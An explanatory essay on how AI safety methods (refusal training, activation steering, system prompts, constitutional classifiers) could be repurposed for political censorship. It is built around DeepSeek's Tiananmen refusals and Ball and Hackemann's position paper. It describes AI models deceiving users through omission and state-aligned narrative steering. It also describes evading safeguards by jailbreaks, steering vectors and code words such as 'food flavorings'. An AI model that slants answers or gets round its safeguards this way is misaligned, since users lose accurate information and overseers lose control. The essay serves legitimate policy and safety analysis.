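# Refusal training, activation steering and content filters as tools of ideological enforcement

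## What are these methods, and what is the worry about them?

Refusal training, activation steering and content filters are methods for controlling what an AI model will say. Developers use them mainly to stop models from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a bomb. A developer can use the same methods to make a chatbot refuse to answer questions about June 1989 in Beijing, when the Chinese army sent tanks and troops against peaceful, student-led protests in Tiananmen Square and killed, according to the German broadcaster DW, hundreds if not thousands of people. The worry is that these methods block historical questions just as well as bomb requests, and that somebody who controls a model, or who pays for research on controlling models, will want to use them to block such questions.

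DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses the same system to check answers for dangerous content and for compliance with local policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model behind its chatbot, includes the instructions given to a second model that reviews answers. One clause rules out advice on making weapons, and another requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". If the reviewing model finds a breach of either clause, the system can retract the answer. The instructions do not mention any historical event, so they do not prove that the clause on local policies covers the Tiananmen Square massacre, but journalists' reports are consistent with that. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbot began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and put an apology in its place. DW got much the same result in Chinese and in English. The Dispatch,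 a US news site, also found that the chatbot declined the question, but reported that it had described in detail the shootings of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, so violence against protesters was evidently not enough on its own to prevent an answer.

Some of these refusals use the language of safety. International Business Times reproduced an exchange posted by a user, in which the chatbot declined the Tiananmen question as "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". One user's post is weak evidence, but Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested for refusals more systematically in *Steering the CensorShip*. They gave harmful and politically sensitive prompts to smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, and counted stock phrases of refusal in the answers. The largest model they tested refused 25.7% of 513 harmful prompts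 and 43.6% of 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The gap between those figures may be misleading, because one of the two collections of political prompts consists of questions that another Chinese model had already declined. There is stronger evidence that a single model refuses both kinds of request in the same stock phrases.

### Where developers control a language model

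A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of words or word fragments, it calculates a probability for each fragment that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, no line in it forbids bomb-making advice, and developers have to produce or remove such a refusal indirectly.

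In *Position*, a paper on restricting what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish three points where a developer can step in: the data, the training, and the system around the finished model.

Developers first exert control by filtering the data for pre-training, the longest stage of development, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. They remove duplicates, private information and dangerous knowledge. Filtering is the deepest of the controls, because a model can say little about a subject that was missing from its training data. It is also clumsy, because if an unwanted ability survives, the developer must filter the data again and retrain the model. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Siddiqui and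 colleagues add that a model may infer the removed information from harmless facts left in the data.

Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further on much smaller collections of examples. They show it good answers to imitate, or they reward outputs they like and penalise those they dislike. The model learns to refuse requests during this later training.

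Once the model is in service, the company that runs it adds other software that can give the model standing instructions, check what users type, and check the model's answers before or while users read them.

The place of a restriction decides how far it travels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the surrounding software binds only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights goes along with every copy. This matters for models with open weights, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. R1 is such a model. Someone who downloads it leaves DeepSeek's reviewing system behind, but takes along whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into the weights. (That person can also try to train the refusals away again, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which further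 training eroded a model's safeguards.)

### The methods

Refusal training teaches a model, after pre-training, to decline specified kinds of request. Developers train it on examples of these requests paired with refusals, and expect it to decline similar requests that it has not seen. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on more constructive refusals, describes this as the most common approach to preventing harmful outputs. The generalisation is imperfect, and trained models sometimes decline harmless requests too. Partly for that reason, developers have started to soften refusal training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that scores the safety and helpfulness of the answer instead of judging only whether the request was acceptable, so a model may give part of the help a user wants. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Someone still has to write the policy that defines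 what counts as unsafe.

Activation steering works on a finished model while it runs. As the model processes a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations on requests that the model refuses with those on requests that it answers, and use the difference to form a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese Qwen family declined to answer a question about what young people in China think of their political system, but gave a balanced answer after steering. The method is less established than refusal training, and Siddiqui and colleagues note evidence that most steering of this kind works less well than plain instructions in a prompt.

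Those plain instructions usually go in a system prompt, which the operator writes and the model reads before the user's message. A system prompt can set a role, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. The operator can change it without retraining the model. It is also easy to get around, because a user can often word a message so that the model disregards it.

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. It can stop a request before the main model receives it. Output filtering blocks or replaces an answer that the main model has already generated, often based on the classifier's label. DeepSeek first runs a simpler check that compares the user's question with a list of keywords, and sends only matching conversations to the reviewing model. A user would expect an output filter to make some answers appear on the screen and then vanish. When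 this happens, it suggests that the main model could answer and did not refuse, at least in that instance, and that the restriction lay outside it.

All of this work can be called controllability research, which aims to make a model do, or refuse to do, what whoever controls it specifies. That specification is the alignment target, the set of values, rules or instructions that developers train a model to follow. The word "alignment" does not settle whose values those are. Bengio and colleagues write in their glossary that it can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

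Political control does not always end in a refusal. *Refusal Steering* lists subtler responses from leading Chinese models, such as changing the topic, omitting information and giving accounts that follow the state's line. A deflection is an evasive or redirecting answer that withholds help without openly refusing. Narrative steering, as the term is used here, means answering the question with an approved account. Counting only apologies and refusals will miss both deflection and narrative steering.

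### Honesty research and value learning

Two neighbouring fields do not start from a list of things a model must not say. One is honesty research, which tries to make models state what they internally represent as true and to detect when they do not. In a case relevant to this research, Cyberey and Evans found that one of the DeepSeek models held information on subjects it would not discuss. After they steered it, the model could list reasons why the Tiananmen killings are taboo in China, including government censorship.

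A steered answer is not necessarily an honest one. When Cyberey and Evans asked the same model about Taiwan, it first kept to Beijing's position that there is only one China. Moderate steering made it acknowledge that the matter is complex, and stronger steering made it call Taiwan an independent nation. Because the answer changed with the strength of the steering, the experiment doesn't show which of the three, if any, the model represented as true. Honesty research needs an independent way to find that out.

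Value learning is work on inferring what people want or endorse and making a model act on it. The most familiar example is training on human preferences. People judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then use the reward model to score far more answers than people could read, and train the main model towards high scores. This method captures the judges' preferences on the kinds of question they saw. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the reward model may misrepresent people's preferences in situations the judgments did not cover, and that the main model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

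### Dual use, and three claims that need separate evidence

Research is dual-use when people can use it for good but can also misuse it to cause harm. In virology, the standard example, knowledge used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, apply the term to alignment methods, and Cyberey and Evans say much the same of their own technique. They write that a dissident could use it to reach politically censored material, and a criminal could use it to make a model help with fraudulent emails. An operator could also apply it in reverse to make a model refuse more.

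The harm here is ideological enforcement, which means using control over a model to suppress or promote political views on behalf of an authority. Three claims about it are often made together, but they require different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that a method *can* be used for censorship. This is a technical claim that experiments can largely settle. A researcher applies the method to a political target and measures whether the model complies, how many unrelated questions it now declines, and how easily users get past the restriction. A positive result shows that such censorship is feasible, but leaves open whether anyone has done it outside a laboratory.

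A model's refusal to answer a political question does not establish that a particular company or government is using these methods to enforce an ideology. The model might decline because its developer trained it to, because refusal training on other subjects spilled over, or because the texts it learned from had already been censored. Liu and colleagues, who tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, say that comparing models by country of origin cannot isolate the effect of regulation, since models from different countries also differ in training data, design and alignment choices. Documents can supply some of the missing evidence. Chinese rules, for example, require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Such a rule establishes that an authority wants restrictions, but not which method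 a company chose to carry them out.

The remaining claim is that a funder would support a method *because* it can enforce political limits. Evidence of this motive would have to come from the funder's decisions, such as what it requested in calls for proposals, what it turned down, and what reasons its officials gave. The number of refusals can't establish it. A health ministry that pays for virology knows that others could misuse the results, but nobody infers from this that the ministry wants a weapon. Similarly, a government that censors its press and funds refusal training may be doing so to stop people from making bombs, or it may want to enforce political limits as well. Knowing that the method would serve either purpose is not enough to establish the government's motive.

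### A project with several paymasters

Motive is harder to judge when the funder is a group. Suppose four states set up a joint project to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. All four want it to refuse to help with bombs and pathogens. The first state punishes denial of a genocide and wants the model to refuse to write such denials. The second will not tolerate criticism of its ruling party. The third forbids insults to religion. The fourth state's constitution protects all of this speech, and its legislature objects to paying for a model that suppresses it. The project is a divided sponsor, a funding body whose members disagree about which political content a model may produce.

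These states will struggle to agree on an alignment target, but they may find it easier to agree on a research budget. They can fund work on making a model reliably follow its operator's rules without saying what the rules are, and each government could hope to write its own rules for the version its citizens use. That could be the main attraction for the state with the ruling party. The free-speech state could vote no if its officials expect a partner to use the results against critics or to press for the same limits in the shared model. It could also vote yes because its officials want the protection against bombs and see no other way to get it. The two governments would then have approved the same grant for opposite reasons, and unless the minutes of the vote recorded those reasons, readers could not tell the project from one meant only to protect against bombs.

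## Why might a safety method serve a censor equally well?

Those two governments could approve one grant for opposite purposes only if the research would serve both. Ball, a doctoral researcher in machine learning at LMU Munich, and Hackemann, a political scientist, argue that it would in their position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. In July 2026 the paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that two chairs read all the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically. They praised this one for compelling real-world evidence and for challenging researchers who assume that they are "a force for good". However, a position paper argues for a view, and this one could win without anyone testing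 its argument by experiment.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with "human intentions and values", which doesn't specify which humans. An earlier essay in The Gradient, *The Artificiality of Alignment*, argued that when people speak of aligning AI with what we want, "we" means private companies, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic.

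Nothing in these methods determines whose intentions they serve. A training routine rewards whatever answers its examples mark as good, and a filter blocks whatever its labels mark as bad. A censor can replace the examples and labels without changing the rest of the software.

Progress in alignment therefore also helps a malicious actor who controls a model, although no researcher intended it. If researchers build a classifier that misses fewer requests for bomb recipes, a censor may be able to relabel the data and miss fewer questions about protests. Similarly, when researchers block a jailbreak, which is a message worded to get around a model's restrictions, they may stop dissidents as well as bomb-makers from using it.

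Ball and Hackemann distinguish this danger from the usual worry about misalignment, in which an AI pursues a wrong goal of its own. Here the AI does what it is told, and a person is at fault. That person may act for a government or for a company that trains models. Governments usually do not build models, but they can pass laws that bind the companies and forbid alternatives. The companies choose the data, the training objectives and the people who judge the answers.

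Someone could reserve the word "alignment" for systems that do what is morally right, which would exclude any censor's chatbot, but the software would be the same. The argument depends on the premise that the methods work equally well for any purpose, which may be true of some methods and false of others. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a similar premise for hypothetical future AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that some approaches, in principle, need not. They consider this trade-off an empirical question and think a milder form of it might exist for today's systems.

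Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments under his post *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022), calls it implausible that AI could serve "humanity's overall values" but not those of a subset of humanity. One commenter replied that a small, isolated group may not have well-defined values, so a system that works out what people would want after long reflection might do nothing for such a group. Nobody has built a system like that, and Christiano's doubt seems right about refusal training and filters.

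### Censorship, manipulation and misuse

Ball and Hackemann distinguish between censorship, which keeps information from users, and manipulation, which distorts facts or slants answers, often without users noticing. Refusing to discuss the Tiananmen killings is censorship in this sense, and narrative steering is manipulation. Omission is both, because an answer that recounts the 1989 protests but leaves out the shooting withholds a fact and gives a false picture.

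In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on questions about political figures. They count refusals, error messages and canned denials as hard censorship, and selective omission or downplaying as soft censorship. This distinction is easier to apply in a test than one based on intent, because a researcher can look for missing facts without deciding whether anyone meant to manipulate the reader.

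Every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann give two conditions, either of which is sufficient for misuse. The first is that the use violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression, thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The second is that it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

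The human-rights condition settles some of the disputes in the imagined four-state project. A model that will not criticise the ruling party clearly violates it. Refusing to write genocide denials or to insult a religion is a harder case, because the Declaration permits legal limits that protect the rights of others and public order. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

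The private-interest condition may cover too much. *AI Alignment Is Censorship* (Wang and Göksel) reports that in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as registration and polling places. A chatbot can easily get a polling place wrong, so the instruction may have protected voters, but it also withheld lawful, useful information and spared the company embarrassment. Whether it counts as misuse depends partly on which of these effects the company cared about.

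### What each method costs a censor

Ball and Hackemann group the methods by the stage at which a developer applies them, and rate each group on what a person would need to misuse it. They put refusal training in the middle column of their comparison, and system prompts, safety classifiers and output filters in the right-hand column.

| | Filtering pre-training data | Training after pre-training | Control while the model runs |
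|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The cheap methods are those applied closest to the user. Elon Musk's company apparently shifted the politics of its chatbot Grok just by editing the system prompt, whereas few organisations could afford to filter the pre-training data and train a new model. Wang and Göksel also found that each layer nearer the user is slightly cheaper and easier to circumvent. They add that developers train new models partly on text generated by older ones, so a restriction in one generation can pass into the next.

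A company can remove a named event from the training data with a list of banned words or websites, but to remove a viewpoint it needs a classifier that recognises it. In later training, a company that relies on human judges needs new judgments and a new reward model to change its policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed methods that train a model from written principles instead. With these methods, a company can edit the principles and reuse most of the rest, so it takes less work to update a safety policy or to rewrite a model's politics.

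The ratings are broad judgments rather than measurements, and none compares a political target with a dangerous one. The table puts refusing a bomb request and refusing a history question in the same column and lists both as requiring the same resources, so it cannot be used as evidence that they do.

### Is a political target as easy as a dangerous one?

Ball and Hackemann claim that malicious actors may "easily" misuse alignment methods. LMU Munich's notice about the paper's award, *Sarah Ball receives Outstanding Paper Award* (2026), makes the stronger claim that such actors could turn the methods into tools of censorship "just as easily". To test that comparison, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same budget, once to refuse dangerous requests and once to refuse political ones, and compare the results. Ball and Hackemann collect documented cases of political use,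 which support the weaker claim.

Political categories are probably harder to specify. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1, distinguishes restrictions shared across the industry from those that appear in one model but not in a reference group of others. It counts refusals to explain how to make weapons or break into computer networks among the shared ones. A developer can borrow definitions and examples for those refusals from other developers, but a censor has to draw up a private list and revise it whenever an official falls from favour or a new scandal breaks. Some of the political prohibitions are also very vague. Chinese rules forbid output that harms "the nation's image", which almost any bad news could do.

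Context also makes it harder to identify what to censor. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) compared posts that had disappeared from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, with posts that had stayed up. All of them contained sensitive keywords, so the keywords alone did not determine which posts disappeared. Human readers more often saw potential for collective action, such as riots or protests, in the censored posts.

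The same study gives a censor some encouragement, however. Its classifier, trained on examples of both kinds, predicted censorship significantly better than people without expertise did. Those people could not reliably tell which posts would go, but a program could learn much of the pattern from past decisions. A government with a large archive of deletions may not need to define its categories at all. (A government that is new to censorship has no such archive, and posts on a public platform differ from questions put privately to a chatbot.)

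A censor may also tolerate more mistaken refusals than a company would. A company that wants its model to refuse bomb recipes loses customers if the model also refuses chemistry students' questions, but a censor may not care if a chatbot refuses harmless questions about Beijing in June 1989 along with the unwelcome ones. A political restriction on named people and events is therefore probably no harder to build than a restriction on dangerous content, and could well be easier. Restricting content about subversion or the nation's image looks harder, at least for anyone who wants the model to stay useful for discussing news, law or history.

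### What a censor gains over bans and keyword lists

Governments censored the internet long before chatbots existed, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government could simply ban a model. Their example is China, where Western models are not available. They don't answer this objection directly, but a fairly good answer is that a ban removes a foreign model without replacing it. A government that wants AI in its offices and schools needs a model that works and also keeps to the official line.

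Keyword lists can block some of what a censor wants removed, and DeepSeek uses one, but they miss euphemisms and misspellings and catch innocent sentences that contain a listed word. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Xiao Qiang, who researches Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, as expecting a language model trained for the task to be more efficient and finer-grained than keyword filtering and manual review. Xiao was talking about policing what people write online, but the advantage should extend to the classifiers that check a chatbot's answers, since they also judge the meaning of a text.

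The larger gain for a censor is being able to replace what the user reads. A keyword list can only block a sentence, but a developer can train a model to give an approved account instead. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, suggests that subtle rewording may work better than an open refusal and be harder to detect. An audit of a model's answers cannot show how readers respond to them, so the claim that rewording works better is still a conjecture. The claim about detection is easier to accept, because a fluent answer with a gap in it doesn't alert people, as a refusal does, that there is something to look up elsewhere.

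Unlike a national ban, a restriction in a model's weights also applies in every copy, including those used abroad. Ball and Hackemann suggest that restrictions could spread for commercial reasons too, because a company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules to all its users than to maintain regional versions. They cite Google's past censorship of its search results as evidence that companies comply with Chinese law. It is good evidence of compliance, but it does not show that a company would impose the same limits on users elsewhere.

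A censor may, however, find the new methods too unreliable. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with China's censorship law as "a unique and complex challenge" for companies that run language models. When presenting the study, Ablove and colleagues warn that alignment may not be reliable enough for strict information controls, and point out that services such as WeChat have spent years developing targeted blocking. Older forms of censorship also affect language models without any help from alignment research. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the texts available for training.

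Christiano makes the related point that developers have other, cruder ways to change a model's behaviour. If so, alignment research helps a censor only by making control more refined. This helps little if the censor wants a chatbot to stay silent about one massacre, because a keyword list and an output filter will mostly suffice. A censor who wants a model that talks readily about Chinese history but leaves the massacre out gains much more.

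### Should the research stop, or is the risk exaggerated?

Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that alignment research should stop. Its supporters could ask, on libertarian grounds, why researchers should protect adults from material they requested. People can write radical pamphlets in Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect them. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the virtual private networks that let people get around national internet blocks.

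The comparison with Word is weak because Word does not supply the instructions for the bomb. Ball and Hackemann themselves reply that missing or faulty safeguards do serious harm. They cite reported suicides linked to chatbots, the help AI could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage it could do as it acts with less supervision. This is a good argument against ending all alignment research, but it is less useful to a funder choosing between projects. A funder could pay for work that protects distressed users and still hesitate over a method that deletes knowledge from a model so thoroughly that no jailbreak recovers it. That thoroughness would make the method valuable for removing dangerous knowledge about pathogens, and would also make it attractive to a censor.

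Ball and Hackemann argue that the protections offered by constitutions, independent courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act depend on a strong rule of law and a state able and willing to check compliance, even by foreign models. Others may think these protections already restrain governments and companies enough to make the warning exaggerated, but many countries have no comparable legislation. Ball and Hackemann expect the US constitution to stop the government from ordering censorship, but think it might protect a company that slants its own model.

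Christiano gave a different reason not to blame the research in a post written soon after ChatGPT appeared. He defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want, and separated it from decisions about what to want. If researchers solve this problem, he argued, developers will be able to choose whether their models comment on current politics. Developers can choose differently, customers can pick among them, and legislators can set limits. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, and he feared that anger at timid, inoffensive chatbots would turn people against the work meant to prevent it. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepted the point about a backlash but objected to treating work on existential safety as separate from present-day uses.

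Christiano does not dispute Ball and Hackemann's premise, and allows in the comments that alignment may facilitate the uses people object to. He advises those people to fight the uses, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody can control AI. This advice is reasonable for people who can vote or sue, but it offers little to people living under the censor, who are Ball and Hackemann's main concern. Three months after the conference, a detailed published rebuttal of the paper itself is hard to find.

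### Would the proposed remedies work?

In their conference talk, Ball and Hackemann call for public oversight, or independent tests where oversight is not possible. Oversight would depend on companies disclosing their alignment policies, methods and training data, at least to independent auditors, and they suggest extending the disclosures that the EU's AI Act already requires. Wang and Göksel doubt that this would be enough, because retraining a large model costs so much that outsiders can hardly check whether a company built it as described. Ball and Hackemann admit that disclosure also fails when the state that would enforce it is the censor.

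Ball and Hackemann want benchmarks that outsiders can run without a company's help. Existing tests tend to cover one country, one kind of subject or the left–right divide. They want tests that cover politics worldwide, check for authoritarian leanings and are updated as events unfold. An auditor could catch open refusals this way, but omissions are harder to catch, and results can vary with the version tested. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found much less censorship in the full R1 model, reached through DeepSeek's official interface, than earlier researchers had found in smaller models derived from it. The difference between the models is a likely explanation, so a clean result for one model is weak evidence about a company's other products.

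Public awareness is the weakest of the proposals. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even short lessons can help people recognise misinformation, but a reader who has never heard of an event will not notice that an answer omits it. They also ask researchers to write honestly about misuse in their papers. ICML's guidelines allow a stock sentence in many cases, and an analysis of similar statements at another conference found that most authors engaged with the question superficially. Better statements might persuade some researchers to choose different projects, but they would not restrain a government that already has the published method.

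Competition would help more, because people who distrust one model could ask another. Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be neutral and want to prevent dependence on one company or one country. Noels and colleagues also call for ideological and geographic diversity among models. Christiano expected a few competing developers to run the largest training projects. A commenter worried that they might all give their models the same ideology. Christiano thought this would probably be illegal if it served the companies' preferences rather than their customers'. He added that it would most likely happen as a move by the dominant faction in a wider political conflict, and that the law might not help much then.

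A single joint project is hard to reconcile with this remedy. If the four states pool their money and experts in one frontier model and close or underfund their national projects, they remove the rivals that users would turn to. They also make audits harder. *R1dacted* identifies a local restriction by comparing a model with others that lack it. If every available model has the same restriction, this comparison cannot distinguish censorship from an industry norm.

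The states could restore some variety by training several versions from one base model, though all of them would inherit the gaps left by the project's filtering of the pre-training data. If each government offered its citizens only the national version, they would still have no choice. For competition to work, a citizen of any member state would need access to all four versions, or to a capable model from outside the project. The free-speech state could make that access a condition of its funding. The state with the ruling party would probably refuse, because it wants its own version to keep its citizens from reading the others.

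## How do refusal training and output filters take on a new target?

Each national version in the four-state project would need its own list of things to refuse. How hard that list is to change depends on where it enters the training pipeline, the series of steps that turns a base model into a product. Developers can train a model on human preferences, train it from written principles, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier on machine-written examples. In each case, people specify the target at one step, and the other steps would run much the same for a different target.

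### Preference training

OpenAI used preference training to turn GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers from the model for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers broke these rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors, and an algorithm adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores.

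The reward model learns from a short formula. For each pair of answers, let r_w be the score of the one the contractor preferred and r_l the score of the other. Training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, the quantity is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the quantity is about 2.13, and training corrects the reward model more strongly.

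Suppose a model gives two responses to a question about a protest, a factual account and a refusal. If the contractor prefers the account, the account's score is r_w, and training raises it relative to the refusal's score. A contractor working for a censor would prefer the refusal. The refusal's score would then be r_w, and training would raise it relative to the account's score.

The model therefore learns the target from the contractors' judgments, which the developer shapes by choosing the contractors and writing their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the trained model reflects the preferences of these contractors and of OpenAI's researchers rather than human values in general.

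Even a minor instruction can affect the finished model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about what one can know. When a user asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible for such answers. If so, an instruction to reward "balance" on a massacre could make a model vague about it without anyone writing a refusal.

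InstructGPT mostly did what users asked, even when this could cause harm, because the researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training. The researchers noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse. Contractors would write refusals as example answers and rank them above helpful ones. A censor could take the prompts from an existing bank of forbidden questions, like those Chinese regulators reportedly require companies to keep.

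The optimisation step also includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version that imitated the example answers. This stops the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. A censor who replaced the rankings but kept the old example answers would probably get a weaker effect, because the penalty would hold the model close to its earlier behaviour.

### Training from written principles

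Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, removes the need to collect human judgments for each new target. As Ball and Hackemann describe it, written principles guide the critique and revision of the model's answers. This process produces preferences between answers, which the developer uses in place of human preferences during reinforcement learning, where rewards adjust the model's weights.

Here the text of the principles sets the target. To take two invented examples, a principle could favor the answer that gives less help to someone building a weapon, or the answer that does less damage to the state's reputation. The drafting, criticism, rewriting and reinforcement learning would be the same for either.

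OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers. According to Ball and Hackemann, safety training of this kind requires neither human-written reasoning nor human preferences. The policies define the target. Because the model reasons about each request, a policy can include exceptions, such as allowing a toxicology lecture but not a recipe for poison. A censor could likewise try to permit questions about the Chinese economy in 1989 but forbid questions about the army's actions that June.

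After editing the written principles, the developer still has to produce new training material and retrain the model, but software does most of this work. Written principles are also easier to audit than thousands of rankings, provided that the company hands over the text it really used. Even then, much is left to interpretation. If a principle forbids harm to "the nation's image", the model that criticises the drafts has to decide how that phrase applies in each case, and its earlier training will influence those decisions.

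### Classifiers trained on synthetic examples

Anthropic has also used written rules to train safety classifiers, which leave the main model unchanged. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution" that lists restricted and permitted content, and "harmful" means only that something is on the restricted list. In the chemical weapons version, the restricted list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines. It also includes making a bomb and planning a school shooting, because this classifier only has to detect chemical weapons.

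Anthropic's researchers then turn the lists into a working filter:

1. A language model without training in refusal writes queries on the subjects in both lists, along with answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks.
3. The researchers add a pool of harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the whole collection. One checks the user's message. The other reads the answer as the main model generates it, and estimates after each fragment whether the complete answer will be harmful.
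4. The researchers choose the score at which the system blocks a message or cuts off an answer. They use conversations with real users to keep mistaken refusals below a set limit.

The two lists, of restricted and permitted content, define the target. A political version might restrict accounts of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 and permit tourist information about the city. Sharma and colleagues did not test a political version, so we can only infer from the design that such a switch would be easy. They did change the target once, but that change was much smaller than one from weapons to history. Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they later trained new classifiers from a separate constitution for chemical weapons alone.

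The prototype was hard to defeat. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

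The improved version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader weapons constitution, about 1.74% of ordinary traffic was wrongly refused. This rough comparison suggests that a wider rule blocks more innocent questions, which would be a problem for a censor whose rules are broad and vague.

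*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less compute. The earlier design checked questions and answers separately, and attackers had got dangerous answers past it by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. To address this, the new classifier reads each answer together with the question.

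To save compute, a probe checks all traffic first and sends only some of it to this classifier. The probe multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score. This takes almost no extra compute because the main model has already calculated the activations. The probe only reads them, whereas a steering vector changes them. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier, and the system then combined the two scores to decide what to block.

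That trial ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the system refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would take roughly 1% more computing. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic calls the new refusal rate an 87% drop, which is correct if one starts from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later build of the old two-classifier design, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed roughly 8 and 40 times as much computing as the final system. Most of the recent progress is therefore in cost. (The 0.05% also includes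 every query that the system refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct.)

### What must be redone when the rule changes

| | Where the target enters | What a new rule requires | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Contractors' judgments | New instructions, example answers and rankings on the subject, a new reward model, another round of optimisation | The base model, the software, rankings on other subjects |
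| Constitutional AI | Written principles | Edited principles, new machine-made revisions and preferences, more training | The base model, the software, many of the prompts |
| Deliberative alignment | Written policies | Edited policies, new training in reasoning about them | The base model, the software, many of the prompts |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Lists of restricted and permitted content | Edited lists, new synthetic examples, a retrained classifier and probe, new thresholds and attack tests | The main model, the software for writing and disguising examples, the pool of harmless conversations |

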